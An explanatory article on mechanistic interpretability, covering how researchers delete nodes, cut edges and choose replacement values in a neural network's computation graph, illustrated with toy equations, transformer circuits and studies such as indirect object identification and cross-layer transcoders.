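# Deleting Nodes and Rewiring Edges in a Neural Network's Computation Graph as Causal Tests

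## Neural networks as graphs that can be edited

A neural network computes its output from an input through a series of arithmetic steps, each using the results of earlier ones. One run through all the steps is called a forward pass. Anyone with the network's code and weights can record every intermediate result of a pass, or change one partway through and let the remaining steps run on the altered value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the algorithms a trained network carries out, use such changes as experiments. They remove a part of the network, disconnect it or give it input from elsewhere, and treat the change in the output as evidence of what the part was doing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) compares this approach to standard methods in neuroscience, where researchers have long used damage to a brain region as a clue to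 its function.

Researchers write the forward pass as a computation graph to define exactly what "a part" is and what "removing" it means. The nodes are intermediate results, and directed edges show which result feeds which. The graph has no cycles, since no result in a forward pass depends on itself. A node's activation is its value on a particular input. A structural edit is any change to which nodes the computation uses or which node feeds which.

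### The graph of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum that later components read from and add to. The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, here small two-layer networks). An attention head moves information between token positions. For each token, it computes weights for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the token's stream. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits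 into probabilities for the next token.

McGrath and colleagues write the update at position $t$ in layer $l$ as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l, \qquad a_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}(z_{\le t}^{l-1}), \qquad m_t^l = \mathrm{MLP}(z_t^{l-1}),$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the attention layer and $m$ the output of the MLP. The subscript $\le t$ means that attention reads the current position and the ones before it, so edges never run from a later token to an earlier one.

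Applying the first equation layer after layer gives

$$z_t^L = z_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a_t^l + m_t^l\right).$$

The final stream is the original token vector plus everything the components have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component in the ninth layer reads a sum that contains the output of every component in the eight layers below it, so each of those components has a direct edge to it.

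Attention layers can be divided further, into heads. A transformer is usually described as joining the outputs of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into one block per head and show that the product equals a sum of separate terms, each of which is one head's output multiplied by its own block. Each head therefore makes its own addition to the stream and can be treated as its own node. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI on which much of this work has been done, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. That gives 144 head nodes, or 144 per token position if the researcher treats positions separately.

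Small differences in architecture change which edges the graph has. In the equations above, a layer's attention heads and MLP both read $z^{l-1}$, so neither feeds the other. In the sequential design that Elhage and colleagues describe, the MLP reads the stream after the heads have added to it, so the graph needs an edge from each head to the MLP in the same layer.

### Equations, and replacing one of them

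A drawing of nodes and arrows does not yet say what would happen if somebody changed a node. For that, researchers borrow the structural causal model from the theory of causal inference. In the definition that McGrath and colleagues use, a model has four ingredients:

- exogenous variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables $V$, whose values the model computes;
- a set $F$ of deterministic functions, one per endogenous variable, so that $v_i = f_i(pa_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's parents, the nodes with an edge into it;
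- a probability distribution $P(u)$ over the exogenous variables.

A neural network fits this definition almost directly. The input is the exogenous variable, the activations and output are the endogenous variables, the network's operations are the functions, and the researcher's choice of test inputs determines the distribution. McGrath and colleagues write that "the compute graph is the causal graph". They limit this claim to the network's inner workings and take no position on whether a network learns a causal model of the world it was trained on.

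Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal investigation because the code specifies the graph and every variable can be inspected. In medicine or economics, researchers often disagree about the graph, and some common causes go unmeasured. However, a network's code does not show which of the many nodes and edges matter for a given behaviour.

A network of three equations is small enough to follow by hand. Let the input $X$ be 1 or 3, equally often, and let

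$$A = X, \qquad B = \max(0,\, A - 2), \qquad Y = A + 2B.$$

The graph has four edges: $X \to A$, $A \to B$, $A \to Y$ and $B \to Y$. Node $B$ behaves like a common type of artificial neuron, which stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. The output $Y$ resembles a residual stream because $A$ feeds into it directly and $B$ adds to it. An input of 1 gives $A = 1$, $B = 0$, $Y = 1$, and an input of 3 gives $A = 3$, $B = 1$, $Y = 5$.

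An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$, replaces the function that computes $Z$ with a constant function that returns $z'$, and leaves all other equations unchanged. Since $Z$ no longer depends on its parents, its incoming edges disappear from the graph, while its outgoing edges remain and carry the new value forward. $Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z'))$ denotes the value of $Y$ in the altered model on input $u$.

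In the toy network, $\mathrm{do}(B = 0)$ replaces the equation $B = \max(0, A - 2)$ with $B = 0$, which removes the edge $A \to B$. The output becomes $Y = A$, which is 1 or 3 instead of 1 or 5. An intervention further upstream affects more of the network, because everything after it is recomputed. Under $\mathrm{do}(A = 1)$, $B$ is 0 and $Y$ is 1 on both inputs, and the output no longer depends on $X$.

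### Hard and soft interventions

The do-operator cuts a node off from all its causes. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines (2007) distinguish this from milder interventions. They represent an intervention as an extra variable with two states, on and off, and a single arrow into the variable it targets. When it is off, the system runs undisturbed, and when it is on, its effect depends on the type of intervention.

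A structural intervention, also called a hard intervention, makes the target independent of its other causes and alone determines its distribution. A drug trial is one example. If patients choose for themselves, older patients may be more likely to take the drug. Age also affects health, so treatment and health would be correlated even if the drug did nothing. Assigning the drug by coin flip removes the arrow from age to treatment. Formally, the intervention $I$ replaces the treatment term $P(T \mid \text{age})$ in the joint distribution with $P(T \mid I = \text{on})$.

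A parametric or soft intervention changes how the target responds to its causes but leaves the arrows in place. Eberhardt and Scheines imagine a study of income and health. Assigning people incomes at random would be far too expensive, and unethical for those assigned too little to live on. Adding $10,000 a year to each person's existing income is more feasible, and income then still depends on education and family background. The term $P(X \mid \text{parents})$ becomes $P(X \mid \text{parents}, I = \text{on})$. Eberhardt and Scheines treat the two types of intervention as the ends of a continuum.

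In the toy network, the hard intervention sets $B$ to 0, whereas a soft one could add 1 to whatever value $B$ would have had.

| Input $X$ | $Y$, unedited | $Y$ under $\mathrm{do}(B = 0)$ | $Y$ with 1 added to $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

In the unedited network, the two inputs produce outputs that differ by 4. The soft edit shifts both outputs by 2 and preserves this difference, because $B$ still depends on $A$. The hard edit reduces the difference to 2, the part that reaches $Y$ without going through $B$.

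Neither type of intervention is better in general. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that a hard intervention protects against hidden common causes but loses information about the arrows it breaks. An experimenter who fixes $C$ learns what $C$ does to other variables but nothing about what normally determines $C$. A soft intervention leaves those arrows intact, so they can still be studied, but it does not remove a correlation that comes from a shared cause. In a neural network, protection against hidden common causes matters more. Forcing $B$ to zero shows what $B$ does for $Y$, though a separate experiment on $A$ is needed to show what $A$ does for $B$.

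*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) classifies common edits to neural networks as hard or soft interventions. It counts setting a neuron to zero as hard, and replacing the computation of a group of neurons with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) as soft, because the group's output still varies with its input. Node deletion, or ablation, is hard by definition, because it replaces the node's output, everywhere that output is used, with a value that does not depend on the current input. This value can be zero, but it doesn't have to be.

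Patching, another common edit, copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If $B(3)$ denotes the value of $B$ on input 3, then a run on input 1 with $\mathrm{do}(B = B(3))$ gives $Y = 1 + 2 \cdot 1 = 3$. Within the run on input 1, $B$ is a constant and has lost its incoming edge. But a second copy of the network, running on input 3, computed that constant, so one can also draw the edit as a graph in which the nodes that use $B$ take its value from the second copy. Deletion and rewiring are therefore closely related.

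### How software carries out an edit

In practice, researchers make these edits with libraries that insert operations into a forward pass and leave the stored weights unchanged. One of these libraries, NNsight, comes with an explicit theory of what an edit does to the graph. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer-grained computation graph with two kinds of node: variable nodes, which hold values, and apply nodes, which hold operations. Every edge joins one kind to the other. An operation takes in several values and returns a new one, and a value can go to many operations.

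An edit is then its own small computation graph, connected to the original by two sets of edges. "Getters" lead from values in the original network to operations in the edit. "Setters" lead from values in the edit to operations in the original, which use those values in place of their usual inputs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the union of all the edits in an experiment the intervention graph.

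Both edits from the table can be written with getters and setters. To add 1 to $B$, a getter carries $B$ to a new operation, "add 1", and a setter carries the result to the operation that computes $Y$. Deleting $B$ needs no getter, only a setter that carries the constant 0 to the operation that computes $Y$. The operations that compute $B$ and $Y$ both read $A$, so deleting $A$ requires a setter into each. A setter into only one of them would cut only the edge from $A$ to that operation, and the other would still get the original value of $A$.

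An edit cannot create a loop in the graph, so it cannot read a value that depends on the operation it alters or feed its own output back into its input. For example, an edit that changes the calculation of $B$ cannot read $Y$, because $Y$ depends on $B$.

All this takes a few lines of code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, with the prompt "The truth is the". Their code sets three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The standard tool for such edits in PyTorch, the programming framework that NNsight extends, is a hook, a function that runs whenever the forward pass reaches a chosen module. The edit takes six lines with hooks and three with NNsight.

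The 2024 paper describes a system that first records the researcher's operations as a graph and runs them afterwards. According to the *nnsight* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, users now write their edits in the order the network reaches the relevant modules, and the library runs that code interleaved with the forward pass. Assigning to a module's output replaces it with the new value. The page's first example uses `model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0` on GPT-2. Because the output of a GPT-2 block is the whole residual stream at that point, this assignment erases the original token vectors as well as whatever the first layer had added to them.

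### A task, a score and the basic inference

An experiment also needs a behaviour to measure. A standard choice is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The rule is to name the person who is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

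Their main score is the logit difference, the model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

A positive value means that the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. Under softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{\mathrm{LD}}$. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and on a single prompt a difference of that size would make Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but the average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, because every other token in the vocabulary also receives some probability. The logit difference compares only the two names.

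The logit difference also suits the structure of the residual stream. Each logit is the dot product of the final stream with one column of the unembedding matrix, so the logit difference is the dot product of the stream with the difference between two columns. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit difference is a sum of their direct contributions, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream just before the unembedding. Wang and colleagues intervened on the attention heads to trace the behaviour to a circuit, a subgraph that they claim produces it.

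The reasoning behind such work is simple at its core. Run the network on an input and note the score. Run it again on the same input with one node replaced, and subtract:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{score}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = \tilde z)) - \mathrm{score}(x).$$

If the score changes, the node contributed to it. McGrath and colleagues use a measure of this form and remark that a drop in performance after ablation looks like a reasonable definition of a component's importance for an input. In the toy network, with $Y$ as the score, setting $B$ to zero gives $\Delta = 3 - 5 = -2$ on input 3 and $\Delta = 0$ on input 1, so $B$ contributes to the output only on input 3. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs one at a time and found that the model still did the IOI task well except when the first layer's MLP was removed, which implies that this MLP contributes to the task.

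## Choosing the graph before editing it

The toy network's three equations fix its nodes, but other equations compute the same output from different nodes. For example, $A$ can become two copies, one for each reader:

$$A_1 = X, \qquad A_2 = X, \qquad B = \max(0,\, A_1 - 2), \qquad Y = A_2 + 2B.$$

The output is still 1 on input 1 and 5 on input 3, but an experimenter can now delete one copy and keep the other. A lookup table with two entries (1 gives 1, 3 gives 5) also computes $Y$, but its graph is just a single edge from $X$ to $Y$. With no internal node to delete, an experimenter can't use it to test what $B$ contributes.

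| Graph | Node set to 0 | $Y$ on input 1 | $Y$ on input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | none | 1 | 5 |
| Original | $A$ | 0 | 0 |
| Original | $B$ | 1 | 3 |
| Split | $A_1$ (read by $B$) | 1 | 3 |
| Split | $A_2$ (read by $Y$) | 0 | 2 |
| Lookup table | no internal node | – | – |

On input 3, deleting $A$ lowers the output by 5 units. In the split graph, 2 of those units are lost through $A_1$ and 3 through $A_2$. Deleting $A_1$ would count as cutting the edge from $A$ to $B$ in the original graph, so the same experiment can be a node deletion in one graph and an edge cut in another.

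Two functions that give the same output on every input are called extensionally equal. *Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing a complete hypothesis about a network, always allows a researcher to swap the network for an extensionally equal one and explain the replacement instead. Whether two functions are extensionally equal depends on the set of inputs considered. The formula $2X - 1$ agrees with the toy network on inputs 1 and 3, but on input 2 the network gives 2 and the formula gives 3.

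### Four common rewrites

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes four ways of rewriting a graph. Duplicating a node, as with $A_1$ and $A_2$, helps when different paths use one component's output in different ways.

Merging nodes helps when several components jointly compute one feature. In the toy network, $A$ and $B$ can form a single node $M = (A, B)$, whose value is $(1, 0)$ on input 1 and $(3, 1)$ on input 3. After the merge, an experimenter can delete $M$ but not $B$ alone.

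A researcher may also suspect that only part of a vector matters. The rewrite for this case splits the vector into its projection onto a chosen subspace and the remainder. Since $Y$ is the dot product of $M$ with $(1, 2)$, a natural split on input 3 is

$$(3, 1) = (1, 2) + (2, -1),$$

where the first term lies along the direction $(1, 2)$ and the second is perpendicular to it. Deleting the second term leaves $Y$ at 5, while deleting the first brings $Y$ to 0. With $A$ and $B$ as the nodes, neither edit would be a single deletion, because each changes both values.

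If a researcher has a theory of what a component computes, the fourth rewrite expresses the component's activation as the theory's estimate plus an error. Suppose the estimate of $B$ is 0.5 on both inputs. The errors are then $-0.5$ on input 1 and $0.5$ on input 3. Deleting the error node changes the outputs from 1 and 5 to 2 and 4, so the error contained information that the estimate lacked. *Causal scrubbing* recommends this rewrite especially for hypotheses about numerical quantities.

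Many rewrites of the graph are correct but useless, such as a lookup table, which is always available. The function under study can also include the performance measure. If the model's loss is then zero on every input, the constant function 0 gives the same outputs as the model and measure combined. *Causal scrubbing* accepts this because its method is meant to check interpretations, not produce them.

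The choice of nodes can also affect how a test draws replacement values. Suppose a researcher thinks four activations are unimportant and replaces them with values from other inputs. All four values could come from one input, or each could come from a separately drawn input. *Causal scrubbing* treats these as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses, but it advises against a general rule of drawing a new input for every unimportant node, because what the rule requires depends on the choice of nodes, even between equivalent networks.

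### Heads, neurons or learned features

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines the nodes of a computational graph as components "at some level of granularity". Attention heads are a coarse choice of node. GPT-2 small's 144 heads are few enough to delete one by one, but if a head has several functions, deleting it removes them all.

Single neurons are finer-grained nodes, but they have a similar problem. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and networks often spread one concept over many neurons. Millière and Buckner point out that deleting a neuron in such a network disturbs more than the function the researcher meant to target. In a later chapter, *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, they note that the nodes in circuit diagrams typically stand for patterns or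 directions in activation space.

To find such directions, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a = \sum_{i} x_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $x_i$ is its strength on the current input, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This is the estimate-plus-error rewrite. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors* calls $\varepsilon$ an "error node" when it appears in a circuit. The extra network takes computation to train, and the error node usually has no clear interpretation. One concept can also split across several features.

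Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether learned features are worth these drawbacks. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a grammar task in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". For each of four sentence templates, they took 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject or another noun was singular or plural, and ranked the units by a gradient-based estimate of importance. They kept the top-ranked units, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the logit difference remained on 40 new pairs. They also deleted the top-ranked units to check that the behaviour disappeared.

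Arora and colleagues' result depended on which numbers they called neurons. An MLP computes a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, and uses a matrix to mix the hidden units into an output vector. Earlier studies had compared learned features with the coordinates of the output vector. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller than with the output coordinates. With a better estimate of importance, about 200 hidden units were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, roughly as few as with sparse autoencoder features. They suggest that hidden units give smaller circuits because the nonlinear function singles them out as a basis, which it doesn't do for the output coordinates.

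Short templated sentences about grammar are an easy case, and even small circuits can be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same method found 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 by hand, using automatically generated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top prediction for five of the six. Using neurons as nodes avoids the error node, but someone still has to decide which neurons to group together.

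### A learned graph that skips a step

A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of all later MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced this design, replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and draws the graph of the resulting "replacement model". The graph's nodes belong to the replacement model, so using the graph to explain the original model requires assuming that the two compute in the same way.

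*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a case in which they do not. Its authors set the weights of a small two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The inputs are $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

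and the second layer computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and likewise for $c$, $d$, $g$ and $h$. The answer $i$ is therefore 1 only when both pairs differ, and the network always needs two steps to find it.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the expression is true and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's graph therefore had edges from the inputs to the intermediate values and from the inputs to the answer, but none from the intermediate values to the answer. The original network does have that last connection, and cutting it breaks the computation. Transcoders that could write only to their own layer kept the connection from the intermediate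 values to the answer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders* traces the error to the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write to later layers adds almost no penalty, while activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. Some versions also penalise the length of the vectors that a feature writes, but they concatenate these vectors before measuring the length. The penalty for writing to $N$ layers is therefore about $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty for writing to one, whereas using $N$ separate features would multiply it by about $N$.

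The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, but per-layer transcoders did not show this imbalance. When Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, processed the text of the MIT software licence, the cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph suggested general grammatical circuits with a memorised correction on top. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer graph could be correct. A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

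### Token positions and the residual stream

An attention head runs at every token position. If one graph covers all positions, the head is one node, and deleting it disables it everywhere. Arora and colleagues instead treat the same unit at different positions as different nodes. The prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens if each word and the comma count as one, so GPT-2 small's heads become 2,016 nodes. An experimenter can then test what a head does at only the second "John". But averaging results over many prompts requires the positions to correspond. The tenth token is the second "John" in this prompt but could be any token in ordinary text.

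Experimenters have a similar choice with the residual stream. They can draw it as a chain, in which the stream after each layer is a node that feeds the next. This graph has few edges, but deleting a stream node erases everything the earlier layers added. They can also expand the stream into a sum of component outputs and draw a direct edge from each component to every later one. In GPT-2 small, this gives 9,504 edges between heads alone (66 pairs of layers with 144 connections each). Both graphs compute the same function, but only the expanded one lets an experimenter cut the connection between two particular heads.

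Even with the nodes fixed, an edge can represent only a neuron's direct influence on a later neuron, or it can also include influence that passes through neurons in between. Arora and colleagues compared the two measures for edges between MLP neurons and got better circuits from the direct one. About 100,000 edges preserved more than 80 per cent of the behaviour.

### What normalisation adds to the graph

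The expanded graph leaves out an interaction between its edges. In most transformers, each attention layer and MLP reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate $x_i$ by one shared number:

$$\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the squared coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every earlier component affects the denominator, so deleting one component rescales what later components receive from all the others.

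Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and one component writes $(3, 0)$ while another writes $(0, 4)$. Their sum is $(3, 4)$, with a mean square of 12.5. Normalization divides by the square root of the mean square, so the next component to read the stream receives the first component's contribution as $3/\sqrt{12.5} \approx 0.85$, ignoring $\epsilon$. Deleting the second component lowers the mean square to 4.5, and that contribution becomes $3/\sqrt{4.5} \approx 1.41$, even though the first component's output has not changed and the drawn graph has no edge between the two components. An accurate graph would have a node for the denominator, with an edge from every component that writes to the stream.

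Some researchers freeze the denominator at its original value while estimating importance or while pruning. Arora and colleagues freeze it only in their estimates and run the final deletions on the unmodified model, so their reported scores include the effect of rescaling.

### Virtual weights and interference

Without normalisation, a direct edge through the residual stream has a fixed strength. If one component writes along a vector $w$ and another reads along a vector $r$, that strength is the dot product $r \cdot w$. It is called a virtual weight because the network does not store it. It comes from multiplying the matrices that write to the stream by those that read from it.

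To study interference weights, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They used a transcoder to rewrite its MLP as 4,096 features. Writing out every virtual weight separately raised the parameter count from 2.9 million to about 331 million.

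Thousands of directions cannot all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions, so some virtual weights are by-products of the overlap between directions. For example, three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have pairwise dot products of $-1/2$. Suppose each of three inputs should raise only its own output, and each input writes along the vector its output reads. Each input then also lowers the other two outputs by half as much as it raises its own. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

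They found a clear case in the direct path from input tokens to output scores. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on this path raises the score of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this effect, and whenever it changes the prediction, it makes it worse.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight affects the output probabilities. Deleting the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms), and deleting 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. A weight's size was generally a poor guide to its usefulness, but for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were very helpful.

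Large weights can also cancel. One feature that responds to line breaks had its largest positive direct weights from token positions, which suggested that position controlled it. But position also reached the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two contributions added up to a nearly constant amount. A nonzero virtual weight shows that a signal could pass between two components, but the signal's effect depends on when the components are active and what other signals arrive with it.

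A virtual weight is also hard to edit in the network itself, because it is a product of matrices, and changing one entry in one of them would alter many virtual weights at once. Turner and colleagues note that deleting a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

### The assumption of separate mechanisms

Conclusions about how a network works from deletions and cuts rest on an assumption about the graph, namely that its nodes are separate mechanisms of the network. In causal theory, the requirement that an intervention can change one mechanism and leave the others as they were is called modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) writes it as

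$$p_{\mathrm{do}(f_i \to \tilde f_i)}(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \tilde p(x_i \mid \widetilde{pa}_i) \prod_{j \neq i} p(x_j \mid pa_j).$$

Changing the function $f_i$ to $\tilde f_i$ alters only the first factor. Without modularity, the standard rules for working out the effects of interventions do not apply.

Replacing a value in a neural network is always modular in this formal sense, because the software runs all the other operations unchanged. This holds even if the replaced value is not a node in the drawn graph. Asiaee, for example, draws whole layers as nodes but still allows an edit to a single neuron inside a layer.

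For the same reason, a successful edit is no evidence for the graph. A biologist who manages to change one part of a cell without disturbing the rest has learned something about how the cell is organised. A programmer can do this with any graph that computes the right output, including a silly one. In the toy network, let $S = A + B$ and $D = A - B$, so that

$$Y = 1.5S - 0.5D.$$

The output is still 1 or 5. Setting $D$ to zero raises it to 1.5 or 6. A researcher who started from this graph could therefore report that $D$ suppresses the output, even though the toy network never computes a difference between $A$ and $B$.

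Rewriting the equations would not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an equation that links the tides to the moon's gravity. It can be rearranged to give the moon's gravity as a function of the tides, but the tides do not cause the moon's gravity. In a neural network, the order of computation determines the direction of the arrows, but the researcher still has to choose the nodes. The architecture provides a reason to prefer $B$, because the function $\max(0, \cdot)$ produces $B$ and not $D$. This reason is similar to the one Arora and colleagues give for preferring hidden units, and it is weak if the unit is polysemantic.

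Researchers often don't justify their choice of graph. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that most interpretability studies share no theoretical foundations. *Position* (2026), an audit of the field, calls for papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It cites an experiment in which researchers deleted single neurons in GPT-2 XL, assuming that neurons were the appropriate causal units.

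An edit gives better evidence when two graphs predict different results for it. Cutting the Boolean network's connection from its first layer to its second makes it fail. The two-step graph predicts this failure, whereas the transcoder's graph predicts that the answer will stay the same.

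## Deleting a node and choosing what replaces it

Once the graph is fixed, the simplest structural edit is to delete a node, but a node can't literally be removed while other operations still need its value. In the toy network, $B = \max(0, A - 2)$ and the output $Y = A + 2B$ both use $A$, so a program that reaches either line without a value for $A$ stops with an error. Leaving $A$ out of the sum for $Y$ would be the same as setting it to 0 there. A researcher could train a new network without the node, but that network would have different weights and might solve the task in another way.

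Deleting a node therefore always means replacing its value with another, and the choice of replacement can change the measured effect severalfold. Researchers disagree about which replacement is best.

### Six replacement values

Let $Z(x)$ be the node's activation on input $x$, and $M(x)$ the network's output. The common choices are:

| Type of ablation | Replacement value $\tilde z$ |
|---|---|
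| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[Z(X')]$ |
| Random resample | $Z(X')$ |
| Paired resample | $Z(\pi(x))$ |
| Noise | $Z(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M(X \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = a)),\, M(X)\big)$ |

Here $X'$ is a random input drawn independently of $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is a partner input the researcher chose for $x$. The loss $L$ measures how far the edited network's output is from the original output.

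Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean, random resample and optimal ablation meet this condition. Paired resampling and noise don't, so they only partially delete the node. For the prompt about Mary and John, paired resampling typically uses the same sentence with other names, so the replacement activations still carry whatever the two sentences have in common. Noise obscures the original activation without removing it, and the amount of noise determines how strongly.

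In the toy network, $A$ is 1 or 3 and the output is 1 or 5. Deleting $A$ gives:

| Replacement for $A$ | $A$ at $X = 3$ | $Y$ at $X = 3$ | Change in $Y$ at $X = 3$ | Mean squared change, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −5 | 13 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Paired resample (swap with $X = 1$) | 1 | 1 | −4 | 16 |
| Random resample | 1 or 3 | 1 or 5 | −2 on average | 8 |
| Optimal | 7/3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

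With random resampling, half the draws return the correct activation and leave the output unchanged, while the other half change it by 4, so the mean squared change is 8. The optimal constant depends on the loss. For squared error, used here, the best single output is 3, halfway between 1 and 5. The network computes $Y = 3A - 4$ for $A \ge 2$, so an output of 3 requires $A = 7/3$.

The mean activation of $A$ is not the best constant because $B$ has a threshold. Setting $A$ to its mean produces an output of 2, whereas the average output is 3. The mean of $B$, 0.5, is also its optimal constant because $Y$ is linear in $B$. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal for squared error if the output is a linear function of the activation and the coefficients are independent of the activation. They describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

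### Which question each choice answers

Zero ablation makes a component add nothing to the residual stream, so it removes both the part of the activation that varies with the input and any constant part. Mean ablation removes only the variation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the two differ. In a small transformer trained on Python code, an attention head helps to close a string with the right type of quotation mark. One of the head's queries, the numbers that determine where it attends, seemed to be the same on every input. Fixing this query at a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while zeroing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The head therefore depends on the query's constant value but hardly at all on how the query varies with the input.

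Random resampling tests whether it matters which input an activation came from. Paired resampling tests more narrowly whether the difference between two particular prompts passes through the node. Adding noise tests how well the behaviour survives a less reliable activation. Optimal ablation measures how well the rest of the network, unchanged, could perform with no information from the node.

For the mean and random resampling, the researcher must also choose which inputs to average over or sample from. Li and Janson average over prompts from the task they study, while Gao and colleagues average over the whole training distribution. An average over IOI prompts still contains whatever all IOI prompts have in common, so replacing a node's output with this average can't show whether the node helps the model recognise this kind of sentence.

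Averages can also leak information. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, but IOI prompts differ in length and only the longest reach the final positions. If only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. To avoid this, they compute one mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Objections to zero and mean ablation

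*Causal scrubbing* recommends random resampling for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter. It makes three objections to zero and mean ablation.

First, both can give a node a value it never normally takes. In the toy network, $A$ is never 0 or 2. If a node's activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle. Training never adjusted the later layers to handle such values, so their response is arbitrary.

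The second objection is that this response can move the score in either direction. *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Suppose mean ablation raises the model's prediction from 10 to 11. If the correct answer is 9, the error grows from 1 to 2 and the module looks useful, but if the correct answer is 11, the error disappears and the module looks harmful.

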